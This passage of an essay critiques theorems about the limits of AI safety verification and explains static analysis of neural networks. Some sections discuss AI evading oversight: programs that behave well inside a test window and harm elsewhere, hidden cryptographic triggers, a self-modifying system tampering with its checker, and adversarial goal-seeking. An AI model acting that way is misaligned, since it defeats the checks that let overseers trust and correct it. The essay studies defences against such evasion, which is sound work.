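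The argument is correct, but it doesn't need P. Without P, it reduces to a theorem the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which says that a formal theory can't prove high complexity beyond some limit. Hasan's theorem shows that one can't prove "x complies and x is very complex", but the obstacle is proving that x is very complex.

The corollary then drops the second half and states that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant instances whose complexity exceeds a given bound. This doesn't follow, and a simple policy shows that it is false. Suppose the system's output is a single bit, 1 for "brake" and 0 for "don't brake", and the policy is that the car always brakes. A verifier needs to read only that bit to check compliance. The rest of x could be a camera image of random noise, with a complexity as high as you like, and the proof would be no harder. Hasan assumes that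 compliant instances make up at least some fixed fraction of all strings of a given length, for infinitely many lengths. This policy also meets that condition, because half of all possible records comply.

The same goes for any policy that an algorithm can decide from the record. If the policy sets a minimum stopping distance and the record contains the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle, a verifier can prove compliance by doing the arithmetic. For some other policies, such as "the program in the input never halts", no verifier can certify every compliant case. This follows from the halting problem, not from the programs' complexity. The machine that searches ZF for a contradiction has a short description, but ZF can't prove that it never halts.

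Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, so that the verifier only has to check it. This sensible design is another sound checker that errs only by refusing, since it rejects any output without a valid proof. But the recommendation is hard to reconcile with the corollary, because if the theory contained no proof of P(x), the system would have nothing to attach.

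## Do limits on computing time, testing and self-modification rule it out?

A sound checker can avoid the halting problem by rejecting some safe programs. It still has to finish in a reasonable time, and a program that rewrites itself may soon differ from the version the checker accepted. Several recent papers argue that difficulties like these prevent verification even where undecidability doesn't.

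### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intended. They propose that designers start from a finite set of operations proved to have the desired property, instead of starting from an arbitrary AI, and combine those operations only in ways that preserve the property. This gives an infinite collection of AIs that are aligned by construction.

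The paper assumes that someone has already written a "judge function", a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable. Like Alfonseca and colleagues' paper, it does not address how to write the specification.

Its main requirement is that the AI always halts. An ordinary feed-forward neural network does, because it passes each input through a fixed series of calculations. If inputs are L bits long, there are 2^L of them, and one could in principle run the network on each and apply the judge function to the result. Alignment is then decidable, but checking every input would take far too long, since even a 1,000-bit input has about 10^301 possible values.

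Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that runs the judge function on each output as it appears and replaces any unacceptable output with a dummy that the judge accepts. The filtered system always satisfies the judge, whatever the network does, although it may be less useful.

Loops can break this guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, and operators cut it off after a fixed number of steps in case it never does. But an AI agent puts the model inside an outer loop that calls it repeatedly and acts on the results, and this loop may never end. The paper's remedy is a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

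It also proposes a utility function in which a growing penalty for elapsed time eventually outweighs any reward. Unlike the counter, which doesn't depend on what the system pursues, this penalty would make a system stop only if it really maximises the function, and the paper starts from the premise that a trained system may pursue something else.

Halting alone doesn't make other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues write as if it did. A program that halts on every input still has infinitely many possible inputs, and no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it ever gives a harmful output. The counter works because it limits the number of steps and the amount of input the system can read, which leaves finitely many runs. Melo and colleagues do acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system aligned.

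A safety proof doesn't require the program to halt, either. Flight control software runs a loop for the whole flight, and an invariant holds on every pass, however many there are. A system that computes forever without producing any output produces no harmful output. A time limit can still make the analysis more precise, which is why the Airbus engineers declared one.

### All finite machines, or one

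Gumbau Mezquita replies that considering only finite machines just moves the difficulty. The reply relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any Turing machine M, we can write a logical sentence that describes a complete, halting run of M as a finite grid of times and tape cells. This sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts, so its negation is true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures could therefore be used to list every machine that never halts, which no algorithm can do.

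The paper takes this to mean that checking a safety property is decidable for one fixed finite AI system, but not across all possible finite hardware configurations. It argues that an AGI (artificial general intelligence) needs a guarantee covering all these configurations because it may turn itself into any of them.

Engineers rarely need a verdict on every conceivable machine. Astrée's users describe the processor and compiler their program will use, and the proof covers those. If the hardware changes, they can run the analysis again. A system that redesigns itself has to repeat the analysis before each change, which takes time but doesn't require a verdict on every machine.

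Sometimes one proof does cover machines of every size. In this loop, the array a has n entries, numbered from 0 to n − 1:

```
for (i = 0; i < n; i = i + 1) a[i] = 0;
```

Inside the loop, i is at least 0 and i − n is at most −1. The second fact is an octagon constraint, so an analyser that uses the octagon domain can prove that the program never writes outside the array, for any n. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that finds all the true statements of this kind, but an analyser can still prove this one.

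### Hard in the worst case

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking even one finite system can take too long, and proves that the problem is PSPACE-hard for some specifications. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, meaning an amount that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and with no limit on time. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. If P ≠ PSPACE, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that this assumption rules out any sub-exponential method, but that doesn't follow, because some running times are between polynomial and exponential.

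Results like this describe how the work grows as problems get larger without limit. They don't determine how long any particular problem takes. The paper acknowledges that it shows only that some specifications are intractable.

The paper uses chess as an example. The game is finite, but by the paper's count it has about 10^44 positions, too many for anyone to work through. Some statements about all of these positions are still easy to prove. For example, a bishop that starts on a light square never stands on a dark one, because every diagonal step leads to a square of the same colour. Checking this invariant requires looking at only one kind of move.

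The same principle applies to checking flight software, at a larger scale. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting systems to about 2^80 states so that checking them stays feasible, and warn that proving a property of any finite computer would take a much larger computer. Their estimate assumes that a verifier has to go through the states one at a time. A program with 10,000 32-bit variables can have up to 2^320,000 states. Programs of about that size control airliners, yet Astrée checked the A340's on an ordinary PC.

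Airbus could also choose what to verify, and it keeps its flight control computers simple partly to make verification easier. Worst-case hardness concerns the hardest programs of each size, and designers who want a proof can avoid writing those. They lose this advantage when the program comes from a process that doesn't favor programs that are easy to check.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that we should expect the worst case from advanced AI. Yao first proves that checking whether a program is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. Given a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables, we can write a program that does harm on exactly the inputs that make the formula false, so the program is safe exactly when the formula is true for every input. No known algorithm decides this in polynomial time for every formula, and none can if P ≠ NP.

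According to Yao, the problem stays hard even if a few errors are tolerated, as long as the tolerated error rate is below the smallest non-zero rate the program could have. With n yes-or-no inputs, all equally likely, that smallest rate is 1/2^n. Yao then claims that a tolerance of one in a billion, typical of aviation, meets this condition for any sufficiently complex system.

At n = 30, 1/2^n is slightly below one in a billion, and each further input halves it. The theorem therefore does not cover a tolerance of one in a billion for larger systems. About three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below that level, provided the test inputs are drawn in the same way as the real ones.

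Yao makes a better argument about that proviso. A capable system with the wrong goals searches for unusual cases that serve those goals, rather than meeting situations at random. A failure that is rare in testing could therefore be common in use, so good average behaviour gives little assurance of safety.

An intelligent adversary may choose inputs that the tests missed. This is a strong reason not to rely on testing, but it is also a reason to want a sound proof, because a proof that a program never does harm covers every input. Complexity theory has a different worst case, the program that is hardest to check. A hostile programmer could write such a program, but a sound checker with a time limit would reject it when time ran out, so the attacker couldn't get a harmful program accepted.

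### Which of the three to give up

Gumbau Mezquita combines these results into a trilemma. No verifier for the whole problem can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means running in polynomial time. A sound and complete verifier would answer every question correctly. If it also ran in polynomial time, it would solve an undecidable problem, which is impossible, and a PSPACE-hard problem faster than is thought possible.

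Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, proves a similar trilemma and shows that any two of its requirements are compatible. In the paper's first version, the second requirement is "generality", which combines completeness with coverage of every possible input, but a revised version replaces it with completeness. The paper's examples of each compromise correspond to methods people already use.

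| Property given up | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Solvers that search a network case by case for a violation | Correct answers, but possibly after an impractical time |
| Completeness | Methods that compute guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs | Reliable acceptances, but some safe systems refused |
| Soundness | Scoring a model by a learned measure of human approval | A quick verdict on any model, but possibly a wrong acceptance |

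The scoring example is complete only by its own standard, since a learned score can also fail a well-behaved model.

Static analysis by abstract interpretation gives up completeness, as Agarwal notes. The Cousots made this choice because of undecidability, decades before anyone stated the trilemma for AI. The trilemma therefore counts against anyone who promises a fast verifier that passes every safe system and no unsafe one, but not against Astrée or a checker that errs only by rejecting safe systems.

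It also doesn't determine how many safe systems such a checker has to refuse. A sound and fast checker can refuse every program, or it can prove nearly all the programs its users write safe. In a small experiment, Agarwal trained a neural network with two inputs and 32 internal units to give an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lay between 0.5 and 1. Agarwal then used a sound method based on intervals to try to prove this for ten nested boxes of inputs. The method succeeded for boxes covering up to 49% of the region and returned "inconclusive" from 64% upwards. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

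The network was 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so some of the refusals may have been correct. Either way, the 49% depends on this network and this rather coarse method, and the trilemma doesn't predict it.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Agarwal's hardness results to argue against a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use. It accepts that these results do not rule out certifying narrower systems and properties that are easier to check.

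Yao also presents a trilemma, but this one is about strategy. Developers can limit what AI systems can do so that verification remains feasible, accept risks they can't verify, or find new methods that make systems safe by construction. The third option is less new than Yao suggests. Melo and colleagues propose it for AI, and Airbus already designs its most critical software to suit the tools that check it.

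### What a verifier can observe

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any verifier that finishes can examine only a finite part of a system's behaviour, so a system can always misbehave outside that part. In the formal version, a bounded verification scheme is one whose verdict depends only on what the system does on a finite set of inputs, the "observation window". A scheme is faithful if it accepts every system that behaves correctly throughout the window.

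The theorem says that for every faithful scheme, some system passes at every stage of its development while violating the safety property at every stage. The construction is simple. Suppose the window consists of the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. Then this program, which reads a whole number w that is at least 0, passes:

```
read w;
if (w <= 1000) print("ok");
else HarmHumans();
```

If the window grows, the builder adjusts the limit in the next version of the program to match. The builder must know the window in advance, which the theorem assumes.

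This is correct as an argument about testing, and a stronger conclusion holds even without faithfulness. If a verifier checks only finitely many outputs and accepts some system, it must also accept a system that gives the same outputs where it checks but does harm elsewhere. A sound verifier of this kind therefore can't accept any system. Yao similarly proves that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all but is catastrophically unsafe on another input.

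But a static analyser reads the program's text, which is finite and determines what the program does on every input, so it is not a bounded verification scheme. In the example, an interval analyser finds that w can be anything from 0 upwards and that execution can therefore reach HarmHumans(), so it raises an alarm. The evasive program's text must include the code that misbehaves, so the analyser reads that code too.

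Reading the text also lets an analyser prove a program safe on infinitely many inputs. Here w is any integer, positive or negative, of unlimited size:

```
read w;
if (w < 0) w = -w;
y = 1 / (w + 1);
```

After the second line, w is at least 0, so the divisor is at least 1. The analyser has covered every input without running any of them. Gumbau Mezquita infers that every terminating verifier has a limited window, because no algorithm can finish inspecting an infinite domain. That is true of inspecting inputs one at a time, which an analyser doesn't do.

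The paper dismisses schemes that aren't faithful because they either accept nothing or reject some system whose observed behaviour was correct. It calls this a failure of trust. But a system that behaves correctly during the observation window may still be unsafe, so rejecting it may be right. If the system is safe, the rejection is a false alarm, which doesn't make the verifier's acceptances less reliable.

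Agarwal makes the same assumption about observation. The paper's "statistical barrier" applies to verifiers that query a system at n points, and shows that a sound one must fail to certify at least a certain share of the safe systems. In the running example, the answer depends on a threshold, and someone can always place it between the points the verifier queries. A verifier that could read the threshold from the system's parameters wouldn't need to query anything. The interval method in the paper's own experiment works this way, since it certifies a continuous region containing infinitely many points.

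The evasion argument still applies wherever people judge an AI only by its outputs, including when outside auditors can send questions to a model but can't examine it. According to Gumbau Mezquita, the scheme closest to current industry practice is to test a system to a high level of confidence, let it change, and test it again. It is logically possible for a system to score perfectly at every stage and still fail just beyond the tests each time. The paper does not claim that such a system is likely to arise by accident.

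Yao describes a trap that reading a program's text might not reveal. A program could do harm only when its input passes a cryptographic test, which would make finding a harmful input as hard as breaking the cryptography. A sound checker doesn't have to find one, because it refuses the program unless it can prove that no such input exists. But a useful program may contain equally opaque calculations, and the checker would refuse it too.

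### Programs that rewrite themselves

A certificate applies to a particular program text, and an AI that improves itself changes its text. Gumbau Mezquita models this with a rule Φ that turns each version of a program into the next. Φ can be any computable rule that always produces a result, subject to two conditions:

- The behaviour of the next version depends only on the behaviour of the current version, and not on how someone has written it.
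- Φ is disruptive. It turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and the program that never gives any output, which the theorem counts as unsafe, does not become safe.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ leaves its status, safe or unsafe, unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem one level up. "Keeps its status under Φ" is itself a property of the function a program computes. The silent program has the property and the program that Φ spoils lacks it, so it is non-trivial and therefore undecidable. (Counting a silent program as unsafe doesn't suit a property like "never harms anyone", but a small change to the second condition fixes this.)

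The paper draws a stronger conclusion, that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe even when we know the current one is. Its own example shows that this doesn't follow. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer on every input, and Φ replaces any program with one that answers only on the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at the next step. No algorithm can decide in general whether the current version is safe, but anyone who knows that it is can predict that the next one won't be.

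A different rule does give the paper's intended result. Suppose the current version harmlessly prints the text of some program T. Φ replaces it with a version that runs T and calls HarmHumans() if T finishes. The next version is safe exactly when T runs forever, which no algorithm can determine for every T. There is therefore no general method for predicting whether a self-modification will preserve safety.

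Contrary to another claim in the paper, a system can have a lasting certificate even if its behaviour never stops changing. Suppose version n of a program prints the number n and then replaces itself with version n + 1. Its behaviour never settles, yet a one-line induction proves that every version is harmless. The reasoning is the same as for a loop, except that the closed set consists of programs instead of states. We need a set of safe programs that contains the first version and every program that a member can change itself into.

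Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if designers restrict Φ to a fixed set of permitted changes, but says that this restriction gives up some capacity for self-improvement. The disagreement is then about how much improvement is possible within a set that someone can prove closed.

Static analysers have handled self-modifying code on a small scale. Ordinary analysers begin with a map of which instruction can follow which, but a program that overwrites its own instructions has no fixed map. In *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code*, Sandrine Blazy, Vincent Laporte and David Pichardie describe an analyser that doesn't need one. It works directly on machine code and infers how the program uses memory. They proved it correct in the proof assistant Coq and ran it on several self-modifying programs that other researchers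 had published as challenges. Self-modification alone didn't prevent a proof, though these programs are far simpler than an AI that redesigns itself.

### Checking each version before it runs

Designers can also let a system propose any change it likes and check the result:

1. The running version writes the text of a new version.
2. A fixed, sound checker examines that text while the old version keeps running.
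3. If the checker accepts, a small program called a gate installs the new version. Otherwise the gate discards it.

If the first version is safe and every later version runs only after the checker has accepted it, then every version that runs is safe, however many there are. Developers only have to prove that the gate never installs an unchecked version, which is a safety property of one small program, and can do so without predicting whether the next proposal will be good.

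Gumbau Mezquita objects that certifying each version separately never certifies that safety will persist. That's right when there is no gate, but when there is one, the certificates and the proof about the gate together prove by induction that safety will persist.

The paper's other objection is that checking takes time, so a new version may act before its check finishes. The paper acknowledges that stopping the system for each check removes this problem. The system may not have to stop, since the old version can keep running during the check if it is still safe in its current surroundings.

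The running version must also be unable to alter the checker or the gate, or to run new code without going through them. So one property the checker must prove about each version is that it never writes to the checker's memory. Astrée already checks for a related kind of error, invalid memory accesses.

One drawback of this approach is delay. Some of the Airbus analyses took days. If each rewrite needed an analysis that long, a system designed to rewrite itself every minute would spend nearly all its time waiting for the results.

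The gate would also refuse some real improvements because the checker couldn't prove them safe. False alarms may return after each substantial change, and removing them may require changing the checker itself. At Airbus, the tool's makers sometimes had to improve the analyser to remove them. In a self-improving AI, the checker is the one component that is supposed to stay fixed, so someone would have to prove the new version sound before using it.

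This will happen more often as the AI's changes become more inventive. An analyser works well on programs written in a familiar style, and a superintelligence might have good reasons to abandon that style.

### Who checks the checker?

Gumbau Mezquita gives a more formal version of Yampolskiy's regress, in which every verifier needs another verifier. A supervisory tower has one AGI at the bottom, a second that verifies the first, a third that verifies the second, and so on. The theorem assumes that each supervisor can run any program and modifies itself in a disruptive way. Nobody can then certify in general that a supervisor will keep doing its job correctly. Each added supervisor has the same problem, so a finite tower always has an uncertified one at the top.

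The paper argues that the supervisors must be this powerful because a weaker one could examine only a limited window of behaviour and could be evaded. This again assumes that a supervisor works by observing behaviour, which is not true of a checker that reads program text. The deciders in the busy beaver project always finish, so they are much weaker than a universal machine, yet they proved that more than 130 million Turing machines never halt.

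Checking a proof also takes less ingenuity than finding one. Proving that the machine Skelet #17 runs forever required its own research paper, but Coq can check the finished proof mechanically, step by step. Designers can therefore require the AI to supply a proof with each change.

Jourdan, Laporte and colleagues (2015), in *A formally-verified C static analyzer*, show how to add another level of checking without adding intelligence. They built Verasco, which checks C programs for run-time errors using abstract interpretation, as Astrée does, and can combine several domains. They also proved in Coq that it is sound. Jourdan's thesis, *Verasco*, explains that they did this because a mistake in an analyser could make it miss an error, which would make its guarantees worthless.

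Verasco works with CompCert, a compiler proved to preserve a program's behaviour, so Verasco's guarantee about the C code extends to the machine code. Verasco handles most of the C language, but like Astrée it excludes recursion and dynamic memory allocation, which many ordinary programs depend on.

Verasco checks the program, and Coq checks the proof that Verasco is sound. Neither could design a flight control system. The theorem about supervisory towers doesn't apply to them because it requires supervisors that modify themselves, and neither tool does this while it works.

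The regress still doesn't end in certainty, because someone has to trust Coq, the hardware it runs on, and the mathematical description of C that the proof uses. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so some trust in the axioms must remain too. Yampolskiy is right that confidence never reaches 100%. But the remaining doubt here is about fixed programs and definitions, which people can study for years and rebuild independently, whereas in the tower of AGIs it is about the loyalty and competence of a mind that keeps changing.

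The tower is a fair model of some real proposals for "scalable oversight", in which researchers hope AI systems of similar or lesser ability can help supervise stronger ones, for example by debating each other in front of a judge. If the supervisors are trained models that judge what they observe, they have no soundness proof, and Gumbau Mezquita is right that adding more of them doesn't produce one.

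### Systems that never stop learning

The persistence theorem doesn't quite fit a neural network that keeps learning while people use it, changing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) perhaps after every conversation. The theorem requires that the next version's behaviour depend only on the current version's behaviour, and ordinary training violates this requirement. As Agarwal points out, one can rescale a network's weights without changing any output. A training step generally affects the original and the rescaled network differently, so two networks that behave identically before the same training step can behave differently after it.

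This offers little reassurance, because the network still meets the premises that matter in practice. If it acts on each update immediately, it runs unchecked versions of itself, and the gate's guarantee no longer applies. Nobody has shown that its updates stay within a set of safe networks if it learns from whatever its users write. And if it can write and run its own programs, it is no longer limited to a fixed series of calculations, so checking its weights isn't enough.

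Its designers could store the lessons, train a copy, and put the copy through the gate once a week. They could also have an analyser treat the weights as inputs with declared ranges, as Airbus did with its sensors. One proof would then cover every update within those ranges, so the network could learn continuously inside them. Wider ranges would allow more learning but loosen the computed bounds, making the checker more likely to reject the network.

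## How does over-approximation work on a neural network?

A neural network is also a program, so an analyser can run it on descriptions of sets of values, as Astrée does with flight software. In a feed-forward network, the simplest kind, the units form layers. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through an activation function. A common one is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

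Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, write such a network as a list of assignments with no loops. This makes it easier to analyse than a C program in one respect, because the analyser handles each assignment once and needs no widening. If every activation function is a ReLU and the property is linear, the question is decidable. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once we fix which ones are on, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can check whether any input breaks the property. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ such patterns to check.

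So the problem is decidable, but solving it can take too long. A network with 300 ReLUs may have more activation patterns than there are atoms in the observable universe. Urban and Miné (2021) note in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

A network is also harder to analyse than flight software because its weights are learned rather than written by programmers. The Astrée team could trace false alarms to recognisable building blocks, such as digital filters, but a trained network has no such parts. Each unit mixes the outputs of many others, so verifiers need general methods that lose little precision at each unit.

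### Verification queries

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) defines a verification query as a network f, an input region P and a set Q of unwanted outputs. The verifier has to determine whether any input in P gives an output in Q. If none does, the network has the desired property throughout P.

Most queries concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) take an image of a handwritten 8 and let each of its 84 bright pixels become brighter by any amount up to the maximum. P is the set of all resulting images, and Q contains every output in which another digit scores at least as high as the 8. P has more than 10^1154 members, so nobody could test them all.

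### An example with two hidden units

Here is a network small enough to analyse by hand. The input x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the output y is never above 1.5.

```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(-x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The network computes the absolute value of x, so y is never above 1 and the property holds. An interval analysis computes a range of [0, 1] for both h1 and h2, which gives a range of [0, 2] for y, so it raises a false alarm. For y to be 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but intervals don't record that h1 and h2 depend on the same x.

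Linear bounds do record it. On this input region, h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add the two, x cancels and we get y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

We can also keep the intervals and split the input region at zero. If x lies in [−1, 0], h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 1. If x lies in [0, 1], h1 is at most 1 and h2 is 0. The two cases cover every input, and y ≤ 1 in both. The Airbus engineers did much the same when they made Astrée analyse each row of a table separately.

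### Zonotopes

Gehr and colleagues describe AI2 as the first sound and scalable analyser for deep neural networks. It encloses the input region in a shape, passes the shape through the network layer by layer, and checks whether the final shape avoids the unwanted outputs. It can use several abstract domains, and it proved many more properties with zonotopes than with intervals.

A zonotope describes each value as a constant plus multiples of some shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the example, x is simply an unknown e₁. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) lies between the parallel lines x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, which gives

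h1 = ¼ + ½e₁ + ¼e₂

h2 = ¼ − ½e₁ + ¼e₃

where the new unknowns e₂ and e₃ cover the gap between the lines. In the sum, e₁ cancels and leaves y = ½ + ¼e₂ + ¼e₃, which lies in [0, 1]. DeepZ, a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, encloses ReLUs between parallel lines like these.

To handle a ReLU, AI2 splits the zonotope into a part where the unit's input is negative and a part where it isn't, applies the ReLU to each, and encloses both results in one new zonotope. This last step can add points that the network can't produce. In a small example from Gehr and colleagues, AI2 proves that the second output is never smaller than the first, but can't prove that the first is never negative. An interval analysis would prove this immediately, because the first output comes directly from a ReLU.

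AI2 can also keep several zonotopes and postpone merging them. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) gives an example of a property that an analyser can prove with two zonotopes but not with one zonotope or with intervals. The number of zonotopes could double at every ReLU, so AI2 sets a limit and merges zonotopes whose centres are close together when the number exceeds that limit.

### Linear bounds traced back to the input

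Singh and colleagues' 2019 verifier, DeepPoly, stores an interval for each unit, along with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier units. If a ReLU's input lies in an interval [l, u] entirely on one side of zero, the bounds are exact. Otherwise, l is negative and u is positive, and DeepPoly uses

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. ReLU's graph bends upwards, so it never rises above that line. With l = −1 and u = 1, the line is (x + 1)/2, as in the example. The lower bound holds because λx is at most x when x is positive and at most 0 when x is negative. DeepPoly sets λ to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the bounds.

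To find the range of a unit, DeepPoly replaces each earlier unit by its linear bound, then replaces the units in that bound, and so on until only the network's inputs remain. An example from Singh and colleagues has two inputs p and q, both between −1 and 1, and computes

s = ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(p − q)

Each ReLU outputs at most 2, so interval bounds limit s to at most 4. The linear upper bounds on the two ReLUs are (p + q)/2 + 1 and (p − q)/2 + 1, which add up to p + 2, so s is at most 3. The true maximum of s is 2, so the linear bounds halve the overestimate from 2 to 1.

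The same substitution helps when comparing two classes. In the full example, the separate ranges of the two final scores allow their difference to be anywhere from −1 to 5.5, which doesn't show which class wins. When DeepPoly treats the difference as a single expression, their shared terms cancel and the range narrows to 1 to 4, so the first class always wins.

DeepPoly could keep both lower bounds, 0 and x, for each ReLU, but the number of combinations would double with every ReLU in a sum. Keeping only one lower bound and one upper bound per ReLU makes the analysis fast enough for large networks.

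CROWN, another family of verifiers, computes linear bounds in much the same way. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), a paper with co-authors at Airbus, treats this approach as a form of abstract interpretation and uses it because exact methods "quickly become intractable for realistic networks".

### Branch and bound

DeepPoly's rule for choosing λ can give a bound too loose to prove a true property. Suppose x in the absolute-value network ranges over [−1, 2], and we want to prove that y is never negative. For h1 the rule sets λ to 1, which gives h1 ≥ x. For h2, whose input lies in [−2, 1], it sets λ to 0, which gives h2 ≥ 0. Adding these bounds gives only y ≥ x, and x can be as low as −1. If both units used the same λ, x would cancel and we would get y ≥ 0.

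The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes, its α values, using gradient descent, the method that also trains networks, to make the final bound as tight as possible. Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so a poor search can make the bound looser but never wrong.

If the best bounds still don't settle the query, the verifier branches. It picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. In each case that ReLU is exactly linear, so the bounds usually improve. The verifier drops any case it can prove safe and splits the others again. The network has finitely many ReLUs, so with unlimited time every remaining case would become linear and the verifier could give a definite answer.

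Each case also comes with a condition that can tighten its bounds. Suppose that in one case x ≥ 0, and the verifier is computing an upper bound on −x over inputs from −1 to 1. Without the condition, the bound is 1. But for any β ≥ 0, βx can't be negative in this case, so any upper bound on −x + βx is also an upper bound on −x. With β = 1, the sum is always 0, so the bound drops to 0. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for multipliers like this one, which the verifier also tunes by gradient descent.

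The number of cases can grow exponentially, so users set a time limit. A verifier that runs out of time returns "unknown", which makes it another sound checker whose only error is failing to confirm a property that holds.

Splitting the input region is sometimes more effective than splitting ReLUs. To prove that a network still recognises a digit after any rotation up to some angle, Singh and colleagues divide the range of angles into small pieces and run DeepPoly on each. A single enclosure of all the rotated images would be too loose.

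### Depth and attention

Small overestimates grow as they pass through the layers. Suppose one layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of those results. Together, the two layers return a and b unchanged. If a and b start in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives a range of [−2, 2] for both results of the first layer, and the same range for both results of the second. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide, even though the network's outputs equal its inputs.

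Linear bounds are exact in this example because the terms cancel, but they lose precision at each ReLU whose input could have either sign. For inputs in [l, u], the gap between the upper bound and the true value is widest at x = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). That is 0.5 for inputs in [−1, 1] and 1 for inputs in [−2, 2]. A looser range therefore causes a larger error at the next ReLU and makes more of the later ReLUs appear to have inputs that could take either sign. Boumazouza and colleagues warn that bounds can become too loose to be useful.

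Transformers, the networks behind most language models, add another difficulty. Their attention layers combine information from different positions in a text. For each position, a layer computes a score for every position it can draw on, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average. The function that produces the weights, softmax, makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. With two scores s₁ and s₂, the first weight is

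w₁ = 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁))

If both scores lie in [−1, 1], their difference lies in [−2, 2], so each weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. These are the tightest bounds for each weight separately, but they allow the two weights to add up to 1.76. If the layer averages two values that are both 10, these bounds allow an "average" of up to 17.6. An analyser can avoid this by also recording that the weights add up to 1.

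The scores are also a problem, because the layer computes them by multiplying numbers that both depend on the input, and a product of two varying numbers isn't linear. A verifier can still enclose the product between linear bounds. If x ≥ a and y ≥ b, then (x − a)(y − b) can't be negative, and multiplying this out gives xy ≥ bx + ay − ab. Three similar inequalities use the other limits of x and y. These bounds are sound, but they loosen as the ranges widen, and a transformer multiplies varying numbers in every attention layer.

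### Training a network to be analysable

Certified training makes networks easier to verify, much as Airbus keeps its flight control programs simple enough for its tools to analyze. In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) run an abstract interpreter during training. Their method bounds the network's outputs for all inputs in a region around each training example, then adjusts the weights to improve the worst result those bounds allow.

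Certified training changes how the network computes its answers as well as which answers it gives. Suppose two units g and h both compute ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], and the output is 3g − 2h. The output always equals ReLU(x), but interval analysis bounds it between −2 and 3. A network with a single unit computes the same function, and interval analysis gives its exact range, 0 to 1. The two networks have the same loss under ordinary training, but certified training favours the second.

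*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) shows how large the effect can be. The paper tests small networks that classify colour photographs, and counts how many correctly classified images a verifier could prove safe against changes to one pixel. One network had been through certified training, and another had trained on images altered to fool it, a common way to make networks robust without a proof.

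| Training method | Proved with zonotopes | Proved with DeepPoly's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| On images altered to fool the network | 1.4% | 94.3% |
| Certified training | 96.2% | 100% |

The network trained on altered images was robust in at least 94.3% of cases, but a verifier using zonotopes could prove almost none of them robust. Certified training made the coarser method work nearly as well as the finer one. For ordinary networks, a low score can therefore result more from the verifier's imprecision than from the network's lack of robustness.

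Certified training usually makes networks less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, ordinary networks classify more than 90% correctly. By 2023, networks trained to be provably robust when every pixel could change by about 3% of its range classified only around half correctly. One reason is that the training penalises loose bounds even where the network is already robust, so it discourages useful weights just because they are hard to analyse.

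Boumazouza and colleagues note that certified training reduces networks' sensitivity to small changes in their input but doesn't eliminate it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the provably safe region around an image may cover changes to only a few pixels, even for a network trained to be robust.

### Rounding errors

A proof about a network can be wrong if it assumes exact arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. In the 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Consider a network that computes

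y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

With exact arithmetic, x = 1 gives y = 1, but a computer using 32-bit numbers gets 0. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would therefore prove that y is at least 0.5 for this input, even though the network would violate that property when run with 32-bit numbers.

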